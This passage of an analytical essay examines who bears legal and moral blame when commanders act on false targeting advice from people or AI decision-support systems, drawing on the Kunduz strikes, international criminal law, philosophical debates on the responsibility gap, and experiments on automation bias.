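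Germany's federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation of Klein and the sergeant in March 2010 and closed it five weeks later. A German court could have convicted Klein of the war crime of causing excessive civilian harm only if it found that he was certain the harm would occur. The prosecutor believed Klein's statement that he had expected none. Klein could also have been charged with ordinary murder, but a lawful act of war is a defence to that charge, so the prosecutor had to consider whether Klein had taken enough care. He concluded that Klein had, because the informant had proved reliable a few days earlier, his account matched the video, the nearest village was at least 850 metres away, and there was no time for better reconnaissance. Since Klein had committed no crime, the sergeant could not be liable for assisting him.

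The prosecutor reasoned convincingly about what Klein believed, but less so about how well he had checked it. All seven assurances came from the same man, so they amounted to a single source. The video could confirm that people were at the tankers but not who they were, since the Taliban dressed like civilians. The other circumstances were ambiguous too. The prosecutor thought civilians were unlikely to be out at that hour during Ramadan, whereas Hanan's side argued that many were out that night because it was Ramadan. A low pass might have sent the villagers home, but the prosecutor answered that it would also have let the fighters escape, and that Klein was entitled to attack them.

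A parliamentary inquiry was more critical. It found in 2011 that Klein had broken some of NATO's rules of engagement and should not have ordered the strike, though it called his decision understandable because he was trying to protect his soldiers. The prosecutor had considered those rules irrelevant to criminal guilt because they were stricter than the law of war.

Hanan and another relative of the dead also sued Germany for compensation and lost in every court. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that individuals could not claim damages directly under international law, because as a rule only their state could. It also held that German law on state liability did not cover foreigners whom German forces harmed in a war abroad, and that Klein had in any case broken no duty, because he could not have foreseen that civilians were there. The first two reasons would have defeated the claim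 even if Klein had been reckless. Germany did pay $5,000 for each of 91 people killed, without accepting a legal duty to do so.

Hanan then took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, which found unanimously in February 2021 that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the press release in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021). The court was deciding whether Germany had investigated the deaths properly, not whether the strike was legal (Verfassungsblog, 2021). Klein had by then become a brigadier general, which caused disappointment in northern Afghanistan, according to *ECtHR Grand Chamber heard Kunduz airstrike case* by ECCHR, the human rights organisation that supported Hanan.

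### Two American strikes

Investigations of US strikes have had similar results. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières, killing 42 people. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a different building, which the Taliban had seized. The crew's targeting system first directed them to an empty field, so they looked for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. Later the system pointed to the correct building, but by then they trusted the description more. Just before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The hospital was on the no-strike list there, but the staff did not notice the match.

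The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. It brought no criminal charges. Its investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of war, but its leaders said the violations were not war crimes because nobody had meant to attack a hospital.

On 29 August 2021 a US drone followed a white car around Kabul for about eight hours before firing on it. Officers believed the driver was preparing a bombing for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation, and the missile killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. An Air Force inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

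These cases are a baseline for judging strikes that involve artificial intelligence. Commanders who relied on false target nominations from people have usually escaped prosecution. If a commander who relied on a program's false nomination also escapes it, that doesn't show that the program created a gap in the law.

### A false nomination under the present rules

The table shows how the main rules apply to the commander who approved the flour warehouse as a target. Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, and the Rome Statute is the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court. The United States has joined neither, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

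| Rule | What it requires | The warehouse commander |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, art. 57 | Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target | Probably in breach, because checking the date of the March report was easy |
| Additional Protocol I, art. 82 | States must make legal advisers available to commanders | No breach, since a lawyer read the folder |
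| Rome Statute, art. 25 | An offender must commit, order or otherwise contribute to a crime | Ordered the strike, so guilt depends on state of mind |
| Rome Statute, art. 30 | Intent and knowledge, unless another rule sets a different standard | Meant to destroy rockets, not to attack civilians |
| Rome Statute, art. 32 | A mistake of fact is a defence if it rules out the required state of mind | Has a defence, even if the mistake was careless |
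| Rome Statute, art. 28 | Commanders answer for crimes by their forces that they knew or should have known of and failed to prevent or punish | Nothing to answer for unless a subordinate committed a crime |
| State responsibility: Additional Protocol I, art. 91, and the International Law Commission's articles, art. 4 | A state answers for what its armed forces do, and owes compensation for violations | The state is liable if the attack broke article 57, whichever officer made the mistake |

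On these facts, the attack was probably unlawful but nobody was criminally liable. The main reason is that a crime requires a particular state of mind, or mens rea. Article 32 does not require a mistake to be reasonable, so a commander who honestly believed the summary lacks the intent to attack civilians, however easy it would have been to find out the truth.

Courts disagree about whether a commander is criminally liable for approving a strike despite suspecting that the information behind it was out of date. In the 2003 case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read article 30 of the Rome Statute to require more, namely that an offender be at least virtually certain of the result.

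Article 28 of the Rome Statute, on command responsibility, has a lower threshold, under which commanders can be guilty because of negligence about other people's crimes. If analysts deliberately nominated civilian homes, for example, a commander who should have noticed but did not could be guilty of failing to stop them. Strangely, the same commander would generally commit no crime under the Statute by carelessly approving a civilian home because of an honest error.

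The analyst and the lawyer are also safe from prosecution over the warehouse, because helping with an attack makes someone an accomplice only if the attack is a crime. An adviser who lies, however, could be liable under Article 25, which covers anyone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one. If the analyst had known about the flour and nominated the warehouse out of spite, the analyst could be guilty of committing the killings through the unwitting commander. This goes further than the Nuremberg test, where the commander shared the criminal purpose.

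Article 57 applies to planners as well as to the person who gives the order, so it covers much of the staff. State liability for a breach is the easiest form of responsibility to establish after a muddled decision, because nobody has to identify which officer was at fault. It is less useful to the victims, because the state can argue that it took every feasible precaution, as Germany did, and the victims may have no court in which to claim. Afghanistan could in principle have claimed on Hanan's behalf, but it had invited the foreign troops and depended on them.

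### When the adviser is a program

If Klein's seven assurances had come from software, most of the same rules would have applied to him. He would still have had to verify the target, his honest belief would still have been a defence, and Germany would still have been responsible for its army's actions. West (2024), in *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, argues on similar grounds that command and state responsibility are sufficient for military AI, including decision-support systems. West sees the main task as defining what commanders need before they can fairly bear that liability, namely predictable systems, training and discipline.

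Command responsibility does not extend to software. Article 28 of the Rome Statute concerns crimes by forces under a commander's control. The statute applies only to natural persons, and a program has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense, so it cannot commit the crime for which the commander would answer. Nor can a commander punish a program or report it to a prosecutor, as article 28 expects commanders to do with offenders. The commander's power to switch it off is control over equipment, not forces. Calling the software a subordinate would also suggest that some of the blame belongs to it.

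Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, tests command responsibility with an example. A piloted aircraft and an AI-enabled one each mistake a school for an enemy command post. The commander knows this but sends both out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks thinks the commander becomes criminally liable once further violations were reasonably foreseeable. For the AI-enabled aircraft, however, the sounder charge would concern the commander's own order, because the machine has committed no crime. That charge would require proof of intent, or of recklessness where a court accepts it. Proof that the commander should have known would not be enough. Jenks is surely right that a second mistake is harder to excuse than the first. If the staff keeps no record of a program's errors, the commander can more easily treat each one as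 the first.

A program can also estimate the risk numerically, which human advisers rarely do. Suppose the warehouse's score of 87 meant an 87% chance of being right, and all forty of the day's nominations had the same score. The commander should expect about five of them to be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is 0.87 to the power of 40, or about 0.4%. A commander who approved the whole list without further checks would almost certainly attack something that isn't a military target.

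Under article 30, a person intends a result if aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A prosecutor could argue that the commander's knowledge meets this test for the list as a whole. The defence would answer that a court must examine each attack separately, and that in each one the commander thought the target was probably military. The defence's argument is stronger under current law, because the crime consists of directing an attack at civilians, not of running a process with a known error rate. The error rate would matter more to the duty to verify, since a commander who knows that one nomination in eight is false can hardly claim to have had no reason to check again.

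Software also makes it harder to decide what information was available to a commander. The Hostages tribunal could hold generals responsible for knowing what was in the reports they received because somebody had written those reports for them to read. A modern targeting system may store millions of records, more than any commander could know, so it would be unfair to treat every record as a report to the commander. It is much easier to justify expecting a commander to know the date of a document that the program cited. Commanders therefore have a stronger defence when a system hides its sources than when it shows them.

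Software has no counterpart to the lying analyst either. A person who deliberately corrupted the training data so that the program would nominate civilians as targets could be guilty, but if the program picked up the error by accident, there may be no one with a guilty mind. Jenks mentions a proposal by the lawyer Geoffrey Corn for "procurement accountability", which would make testers criminally liable if they did nothing about an error they should have known the system might make, such as mistaking a school for a command post. Most war crimes require more than negligence, so this would probably need a new offence. It would also hold testers to a stricter standard than the commander who approves the strike.

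### Is the commander always accountable?

James Kraska, a scholar of the law of war, denies that AI weapons create an accountability gap. He argues that commanders are always directly and individually accountable for every means of warfare their forces use, including AI. This accountability is much wider than criminal guilt, because superiors can impose political and institutional penalties as well as legal ones. His argument is about weapons, but it should hold even more firmly for decision support, where a person approves each attack.

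Its account of the rules is largely right. An army does not have to prove intent to remove an officer it no longer trusts. American military law also has offences that require less than intent, such as dereliction of duty through neglect and manslaughter through culpable negligence. The warehouse commander, who is probably innocent under the Rome Statute, could lose the command and face a court-martial for not checking the folder.

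Kraska's claim is less accurate as a description of what happens. The Navy left Rogers in command and later gave him a medal, Germany promoted Klein, and no one lost a post over the Kabul strike. After the hospital attack, the military disciplined 16 people, not just the commander. Armed forces can be far stricter when they want to be. After two US destroyers collided with merchant ships in 2017, killing 17 American sailors, the Navy dismissed the admiral in charge of the fleet in the region, who had been aboard neither ship.

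Kraska could reply that answering for a strike does not always end in punishment. Klein had to explain himself to investigators, prosecutors and a parliamentary inquiry, any of which might have gone against him. This defence is fair, but it supports only the more modest claim that there is always somebody to question, whether or not that person deserves blame. It also depends on superiors being willing to ask, and they may have approved the strike or bought the software themselves.

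## Is a commander to blame for following a recommendation no human would have made?

Captain Rogers and Colonel Klein were both wrong about a fact, and in both cases they or their staff could have checked more. Blame is harder to settle when a system recommends a plan that looks wrong to every trained officer, because the point of the system is that it may plan better than they do.

### Move 37

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson uses an example from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where good players never put one. AlphaGo estimated that a human would have made the move one time in 10,000. Fan Hui, the European champion and a judge at the match, said afterwards that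 people don't play it "because it's bad". AlphaGo won the game, and later commentary treated move 37 as decisive.

Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance". AlphaGo had trained on a scale that no person could match, largely by playing against itself. It was also designed to maximise only its chance of winning. It would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one, whereas human players treat a big lead as a sign that they are winning. The choice of goal matters little in Go, but in a war a system designed only to take a hill would not take into account harm to the village on it.

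In Simpson's military version, a headquarters system recommends sending a tank into a town. Officers learn to send infantry instead, because enemy soldiers on foot can easily ambush armoured vehicles in streets. Simpson attributes many of Russia's casualties in the first year of its invasion of Ukraine to breaking such rules. The system may have calculated that the town contains almost no enemy infantry, and that a fast tank could dislodge the enemy from positions beyond the town that threaten a vital bridge. But the commander may be unable to see this calculation. The tank's crew may die if she follows a mistaken recommendation, and she may lose the bridge if she ignores a correct one.

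### Simpson's argument

Simpson's case for not blaming her has four steps:

1. A surprising recommendation goes against the accepted principles of military planning, so a commander can't use those principles to tell whether it is brilliant or mistaken.
2. She therefore has only one thing to go on, which is how reliable the system's recommendations are in general.
3. Establishing that reliability is mainly the job of the people who develop the system, buy it and approve it for operations.
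4. So if she uses the system as they have told her to, she is not to blame when a recommendation turns out badly. Responsibility rests mainly with those who authorised the system and regulate its use.

Simpson then extends this conclusion to advice that a human planner would also have given. He argues that once an army has approved a system for operations, commanders are not to blame for following any of its advice. They also get no praise for following it, and he expects this to end the long tradition of celebrating commanders such as Nelson and Napoleon for their instinct.

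Simpson even thinks that commanders have a duty to follow a system's plans if their force knows that those plans achieve the objective better and with less risk to troops and civilians. A patient may turn down a program's diagnosis because nobody can explain it, since the patient bears the risk, but a commander who rejected a plan for that reason would be risking other people's lives.

This means that a commander who loses a hundred soldiers is blameless if they followed the system, but has failed in a duty if they overruled it. Officers would soon notice this and would have little reason to look for the system's mistakes.

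### Can it be nobody's fault?

The people who approved a system may not deserve blame either. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare autonomous weapons with bridges. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a well-built bridge, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because making every bridge strong enough to survive such a flood would waste money that could do more good elsewhere. They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be. Public authorities are to blame if they fail to regulate the weapons, engineers if they don't build to the required level, and commanders if they use a weapon outside its approved conditions. If all of them do their jobs, a weapon might still attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths. Somebody might owe compensation, though, as a drug company may for a known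 side effect.

The paper sets two conditions for this. The weapons must expose non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

These conditions are harder to meet than they look. Suppose analysts working alone get 20 in every 100 target nominations wrong, and with the software from the warehouse example they get 13 wrong. If the software also lets them nominate 200 targets in the time 100 used to take, and commanders approve them all, the force makes 26 mistakes instead of 20. Each nomination is more likely to be right, but civilians are in more danger, so the software fails the first condition. It fails the second if its designers could easily have made the summary show the date of the March report. The nine deaths at the flour store would then be somebody's fault, though not necessarily the commander's.

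### What the commander can still check

The weakest step in Simpson's argument is the claim that a commander can judge a recommendation only by the system's general reliability. The rules of Go limited AlphaGo to legal moves, but a planning system can recommend an unlawful attack, and being good at winning battles doesn't make that attack lawful. A commander can ask whether a building is a school, how many civilians are likely to die, and when anyone last checked the target, without knowing whether the plan is brilliant. The tank example is a poor guide to a recommendation to bomb a place where civilians may be living, because the danger in that example is mainly to the commander's own troops.

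In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler argued that certification cannot replace a commander's judgement. A program trained in cities to recognise hostile behaviour may flag ordinary civilian activity in the countryside. The program is then working as designed, and Filler blames the person who relied on its certificate without considering the setting. Filler also denies that anyone can calculate whether civilian harm is proportionate. Software can estimate the physical damage to a religious site, but not the cultural or political harm.

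Simpson agrees that the commander must confirm that the system suits the situation, but he thinks she then has little to do except accept its advice. Filler expects her to know the limits of its training data, its blind spots and how it tends to fail.

Commanders can be expected to do only so much checking. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert had to confirm each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. Similarly, a commander who had to rework every plan would gain little from a planning system. But she can check whether a building is a school without reworking the plan.

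She can also ask how often the system's strange recommendations turn out to be sound. In an invented example, 950 of a system's last 1,000 recommendations in exercises were sound, which makes it 95% reliable. Twenty of the sound recommendations looked bizarre, as did 30 of the 50 unsound ones, so a bizarre recommendation was sound only 20 times in 50, or 40% of the time. Whenever a system's mistakes look strange more often than its sound recommendations do, its overall success rate will overstate how far to trust a strange recommendation. If the testers never measured this, much of the blame for a bad result is theirs, as Simpson would say. If they did measure it and she never asked, more of the blame is hers. Simpson also points out that even a good record can mislead, because a real enemy adapts.

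In principle, the commander can also refuse. In *Bad, mad, and cooked*, Devitt (2022) writes that when a system's advice departs from expert intuition, people can trust it without knowing why, or reject it and risk a worse plan. Devitt also holds that blame requires knowledge and control. Militaries have some "bad apples", who commit crimes, and "mad apples", who can no longer be responsible for what they do. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good people working in conditions that make it too hard to decide well.

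In Simpson's extreme example of such conditions, a ship's gun has to hit a thousand incoming targets in five seconds, and it fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator is in the loop, but Simpson thinks it would be exploitative to hold her liable for the gun's mistakes. A commander planning tomorrow's operations at a headquarters is under much less pressure, and may have time to send a drone to look for infantry in the town or to ask for another plan. If refusing the recommendation would ruin her career, her superiors share the blame for what follows.

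The argument is less convincing when extended to ordinary recommendations. A commander can use accepted principles to recognise a bad ordinary plan, so the only reason left to excuse her is that the army approved the system. But armies also train and approve intelligence officers, and the judges in the Hostages trial still expected a general to ask for more information when his staff sent him a plainly inadequate report.

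### The responsibility gap

Simpson thinks that somebody is always responsible for a death, even if nobody is to blame. Other philosophers doubt that somebody is always responsible. Matthias starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines. The operator can learn from the manual how the machine will behave, so the operator is responsible when it works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This arrangement fails if the machine keeps learning in use, because neither of them can then predict what it will do.

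One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that learns for itself which ground is safe and then falls into a hole. The operator never directed it there, and the programmer can show that the learning method was sound. Machines that learn by trial and error have to make some errors to learn, so a particular error need not be a defect. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that it can't fairly hold anyone responsible for some of the harm they do.

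In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers, who could not foresee what the machine would learn, or the commander, who did not control its choice. He also argues that blaming the machine makes no sense, because something that cannot suffer cannot be punished. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for the people killed, because the enemy is owed at least that much respect, so he would rule such weapons out.

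Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but can't fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller think this comparison counts against him, because Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also rejects Sparrow's conclusion, arguing that the military chain of command can be used to determine who is responsible.

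Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for now. But he thinks a version of it returns when, for example, a fighter pilot has to rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. This gap is narrower, because the pilot controls the decision to fire and lacks only knowledge. And whoever decided that pilots should rely on the computer may deserve blame for that, as in the case of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

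### Blaming the whole headquarters

The philosopher Niël Conradie thinks the gap appears because people look for a single individual who acted independently. He argues that decisions are rarely free of other people's influence, especially in an army. When officers, procedures and software together produce a decision that no one person controlled, it can make sense to blame the body they form. That body must have a shared procedure for making decisions and be able to respond to moral reasons. Software can be part of the procedure without being to blame itself. Conradie compares the software to a psychopath who contributes to a group's decisions but does not grasp the force of moral reasons.

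A voting puzzle associated with the philosopher Philip Pettit shows how a group can decide something that none of its members wants. Suppose a board of three officers has authority to approve strikes, and its rules require it to approve a strike if each of three questions gets a majority of yes votes.

| | Is the building a military objective? | Has the staff done everything feasible to check? | If the building is a military objective, is the expected civilian harm acceptable? | Would this officer strike? |
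|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence officer | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operations officer | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lawyer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | All three say no, but the rules require approval |

The intelligence officer loses two to one on what the building is, and the lawyer loses two to one on whether the harm would be acceptable. If the officers answer on separate forms, they may not realise that the board is about to approve a strike they all oppose.

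Pettit holds that no individual member can be responsible for such a decision, and Conradie uses the puzzle to argue that the group can be. But it would also be reasonable to blame whoever wrote the rules, since the officers would have rejected the strike if they had voted on it directly. If they saw the result in time and kept quiet, they deserve blame as well. The puzzle proves that a group's decision can differ from every member's judgement, but not that there is a group to blame in addition to the people who designed and ran the procedure.

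Critics object that only individuals can be moral agents, and that a group has no control beyond that of its members. Conradie answers with an example about three men on a beach who see ten children drowning. Each man can save one child alone, but two of them can save all ten by pushing out a heavy raft. Conradie argues that the duty to save all ten belongs to the men as a group, because none of them can do it alone. A critic could reply that each man simply has a duty to suggest the raft and help push it.

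Another objection is that an army cannot feel guilt. Devitt responds to this by pointing out that people do blame organisations, but that does not show they are right to. Both Conradie and Devitt assume that organisations can be morally responsible, so neither gives a sceptic much reason to believe it.

Collective blame can also seem unfair to people who had no part in the wrongdoing. If a state disbands a unit over an unlawful strike, cooks who knew nothing about it lose their posts. Conradie replies that punishing individuals has similar effects. When a court imprisons a murderer, the murderer's family may lose its only income, but few people think this is a reason to stop punishing murderers. He also counts people as members of the collective only if they took part in the decision or had a role in which they could have prevented it, so the cooks are not to blame even though they suffer.

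An officer who is outvoted remains a member of the group unless she leaves it and does what she can to oppose the decision from outside. This is a lot to ask in an army, where people can't simply resign during a war, though leaving the targeting board might be enough.

Conradie's account covers organisations but not the loose networks between them. A system's designers, investors, sellers and users have no common procedure for making decisions, and he accepts that they cannot be blamed as a group. Each organisation can still be held responsible for its own choices, but the harm may come from a combination that nobody chose. For example, a company might set its software to flag every building that scores above 80, expecting analysts to check the results carefully. The unit that buys it might then cut the number of analysts, assuming the company has tested the threshold. To blame anyone for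 the combination, one would have to show that it was somebody's job to compare these two assumptions.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

After an accident, the public often blames someone before anyone has established who controlled what. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash.

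One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people on board died. The stall warning stopped when the angle became extreme and started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. One report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part.

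Elish's account of certification is awkward for Simpson, who expects certification to shift blame up to the people who approve a system. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 had not malfunctioned, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed. Certification therefore helped to shift blame onto the pilots. Simpson could answer that they didn't deserve it, but a commander would still be unwise to count on a certificate for protection.

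The nearest person does not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had already traced it by the time the accidents became public. Elish writes about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability, and a few well-known accidents can't show how common the pattern is.

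The military cases are mixed. Devitt sees a moral crumple zone in the punishments after the 2015 Kunduz hospital attack, because nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems involved. But a general was among those punished, and Rogers kept his command.

### Gaps that institutions create

Filler denies that AI by its nature creates a responsibility gap, and argues that when nobody can say who is responsible for a strike, it is because an institution chose to use the system in a way that left this unclear, whether deliberately or through negligence. Filler describes AI as a possible "moral car wash", in which scores and procedures let leaders feel that they are not personally responsible for a killing. Experiments can test whether people do feel less responsible. Either way, leaders have an obvious motive to say that they knew too little to be blamed. If others believe them, the blame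 falls on operators, much as Elish describes.

Filler's remedy includes better records. People's decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct, but a system can log the information it processed and the options it rejected. The Aegis recordings from the *Vincennes*, though incomplete, revealed the crew's mistakes in this way.

A log can also make a crumple zone worse if it records only that an analyst clicked "confirm" at 2:14 a.m., because the analyst will then look like the person at fault. It also needs to record what was on the screen, who set the score threshold, and who decided how many targets one analyst should review in a night. Filler similarly asks that identifiable people answer for design compromises and accepted risks. The Navy had the *Vincennes* recordings and still held nobody culpable, which illustrates Filler's warning that being able to trace a decision is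 not the same as accountability.

### Where the views conflict

Suppose the commander in Simpson's example sends the tank into the town, where enemy infantry are hiding after all, and the crew die. The system had passed its tests, and she used it as instructed. Simpson would not blame her. Filler would still hold her responsible, and would blame her if she had not learned when the system was likely to fail. They disagree about what a commander owes her troops and about which systems to use. Simpson thinks much of the advantage of these systems comes from advice nobody could have predicted, while Filler thinks a simpler, more predictable system may be ethically better than one nobody understands.

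But Filler also thinks that a commander who avoids a more precise but less proven system to keep a clear conscience is accepting avoidable deaths. This view is close to Simpson's duty to comply.

Sparrow and Simpson disagree about whether an army may use a method of killing that will sometimes kill innocent people with nobody to blame. Part of the dispute is over what "responsible" means. Simpson says someone is always responsible, but he includes public bodies that may have done nothing wrong, whereas Sparrow wants someone it would be fair to punish. They would still disagree if they agreed on a meaning, because Simpson would accept some killings for which nobody is to blame if the risk to civilians were low enough.

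Other positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Elish could agree with Simpson about who deserves blame and still expect the newspapers to blame the commander. Kraska's claim that commanders are always accountable also fits Simpson's view, since an officer may have to answer for a loss without deserving blame for it. Conradie can blame a headquarters without excusing its commander, because he thinks a group and its members can both be responsible.

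How far Simpson's argument excuses a commander depends on what she could have found out. It is most persuasive if she could not have learned whether there was infantry in the town. It does little to excuse the commander who approved the strike on the flour store.

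## Experiments on people who receive a machine's advice

Whether a commander deserves blame for following advice depends partly on how people behave when a machine advises them. Researchers have run experiments on students, cadets and members of the public to study how often advice changes a decision, how responsible people feel afterwards, and how much they actually contribute to the outcome. These are separate matters, since an analyst might accept every recommendation and still feel fully responsible.

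### Calculating a person's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate how much a person contributes to decisions made with a machine's help. They use entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is certain has none. If Y is the machine's recommendation and X is the person's decision, the person's share is:

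H(X|Y) / H(X) = (H(X,Y) − H(Y)) / H(X)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the decision for someone who has not seen the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the recommendation, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. The share is 0 for a person who always follows the machine, because the recommendation determines the decision, and 1 for a person whose decisions are unrelated to the recommendations.

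Suppose that software labels half the buildings in an area as targets and half as non-targets, and that an officer goes against its advice one time in ten, equally often in each direction. Someone who hasn't seen the advice can only guess what the officer will decide, so the uncertainty about the decision, H(X), is 1 bit. Someone who has seen it can predict the decision nine times in ten, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The officer's share is therefore about 0.47. The share is large relative to the rate of departures even when they are rare, and an officer who goes against the advice one time in a hundred has a share of 0.08.

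The measure ignores whether an officer's departures from the advice are correct. Suppose ten of every hundred recommendations are wrong, five of each kind. One officer finds and corrects all ten. Another overrules ten recommendations at random, which on average corrects one mistake and introduces nine. Both have a share of 0.47, but the first officer gets all hundred decisions right and the second gets about 82. An officer who agreed with every recommendation would get 90 right and have a share of zero. An officer who did the opposite of every recommendation would also have a share of zero, because the advice would still predict every decision.

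This happens because Douer and Meyer count all the uncertainty left by the machine as the human's contribution. That is reasonable in their theoretical model, where a rational person knows how accurate the machine is and overrules it only when her own information justifies it, but much less reasonable for a tired analyst who sometimes clicks the wrong button.

The commander's share of responsibility also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose software scans 1,000 buildings and nominates 40, and the commander approves 38 and attacks nothing else. Over all 1,000 buildings, the commander's share is about 0.05. Over the 40 nominations alone it is 1, because the advice is always to strike and so does not help predict which two the commander will reject. An armed force wanting to show that its commanders were in charge could use the second method.

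Even a sensibly calculated share of responsibility is an average over many decisions, and Douer and Meyer do not offer it as a way to judge a single past event. It also describes causal responsibility, not blame. A commander who approved every target nomination for a year would have a share near zero, but could have stopped any of those strikes.

### Calculated, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. Each student played a factory inspector who had to judge from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed a machine's advice. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, so no student could be right every time. Half the students had a large overlap and could reach at most about 69% accuracy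 alone. The others had a smaller overlap and could reach about 87%. Every student worked with two machines, one 69% accurate and one 87% accurate, and then answered questions about their own contribution.

| Student's best accuracy alone | Machine's accuracy | Calculated share for a rational person | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
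| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students' sense of responsibility rose and fell with their measured share, so they had a fairly good idea of how much they were contributing. But when the weaker students worked with the better machine, they kept almost four times the share they should have, which was a sign of overconfidence. As a result, they made more mistakes than they would have by following the light every time.

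In a second experiment, 30 students with the harder task used two machines that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones. One was set to let almost no defects through, so it flagged 80% of all items, and only about half of those were defective. The students relied on this machine much less than on the other. Their measured share was 85% with it and 43% with the other, and their felt responsibility was 4.2 and 2.3. By the same logic, a targeting program set to miss almost no enemies leaves more of the sorting to analysts, who may not have time for it.

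Conditions in both experiments were very different from war. Most of the students were engineers, they learned immediately whether each answer was right, and they lost a point or two for a mistake.

### How often people follow the advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the stakes feel higher by having volunteers play the operator of an armed drone after seeing pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteers saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One photograph then came back without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, but they did not know its responses were random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire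 a missile.

In the first experiment, 135 students changed their answer in 58% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 American adults online changed their answer in 67% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. The robot was equally persuasive in the room and on a screen, and human-like behaviour made it only slightly more persuasive. People were more willing to change "enemy" to "civilian", and so decide against an attack, than to change "civilian" to "enemy".

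Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but the volunteers' mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task. Given that assumption, it was sensible to change their answers. They were only about 55% confident in their own first answers, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If someone who is right 72% of the time believes that an independent adviser is right 80% of the time, they should expect the adviser to be correct in about 61% of their disagreements. The robot's advice was worthless, but the volunteers could not find that out because nobody told them which answers had been right. A commander using decision-support software has less excuse for assuming that its advice is good, because an army can test the software and tell her the results.

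The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, so it cannot show that people trust machines in particular too much. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) made this comparison in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. About 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received a suggestion, which was correct or incorrect at random, from either an AI or a human analyst. They changed their answers 23% of the time. This rate is not directly comparable with Holbrook's much higher figures, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. If the adviser disagreed in about half the rounds, people followed the adviser in at most 46% of disagreements.

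Whether people favored human or AI advice depended on how Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser. People followed the human most often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but followed the AI more when it was described as still in training.

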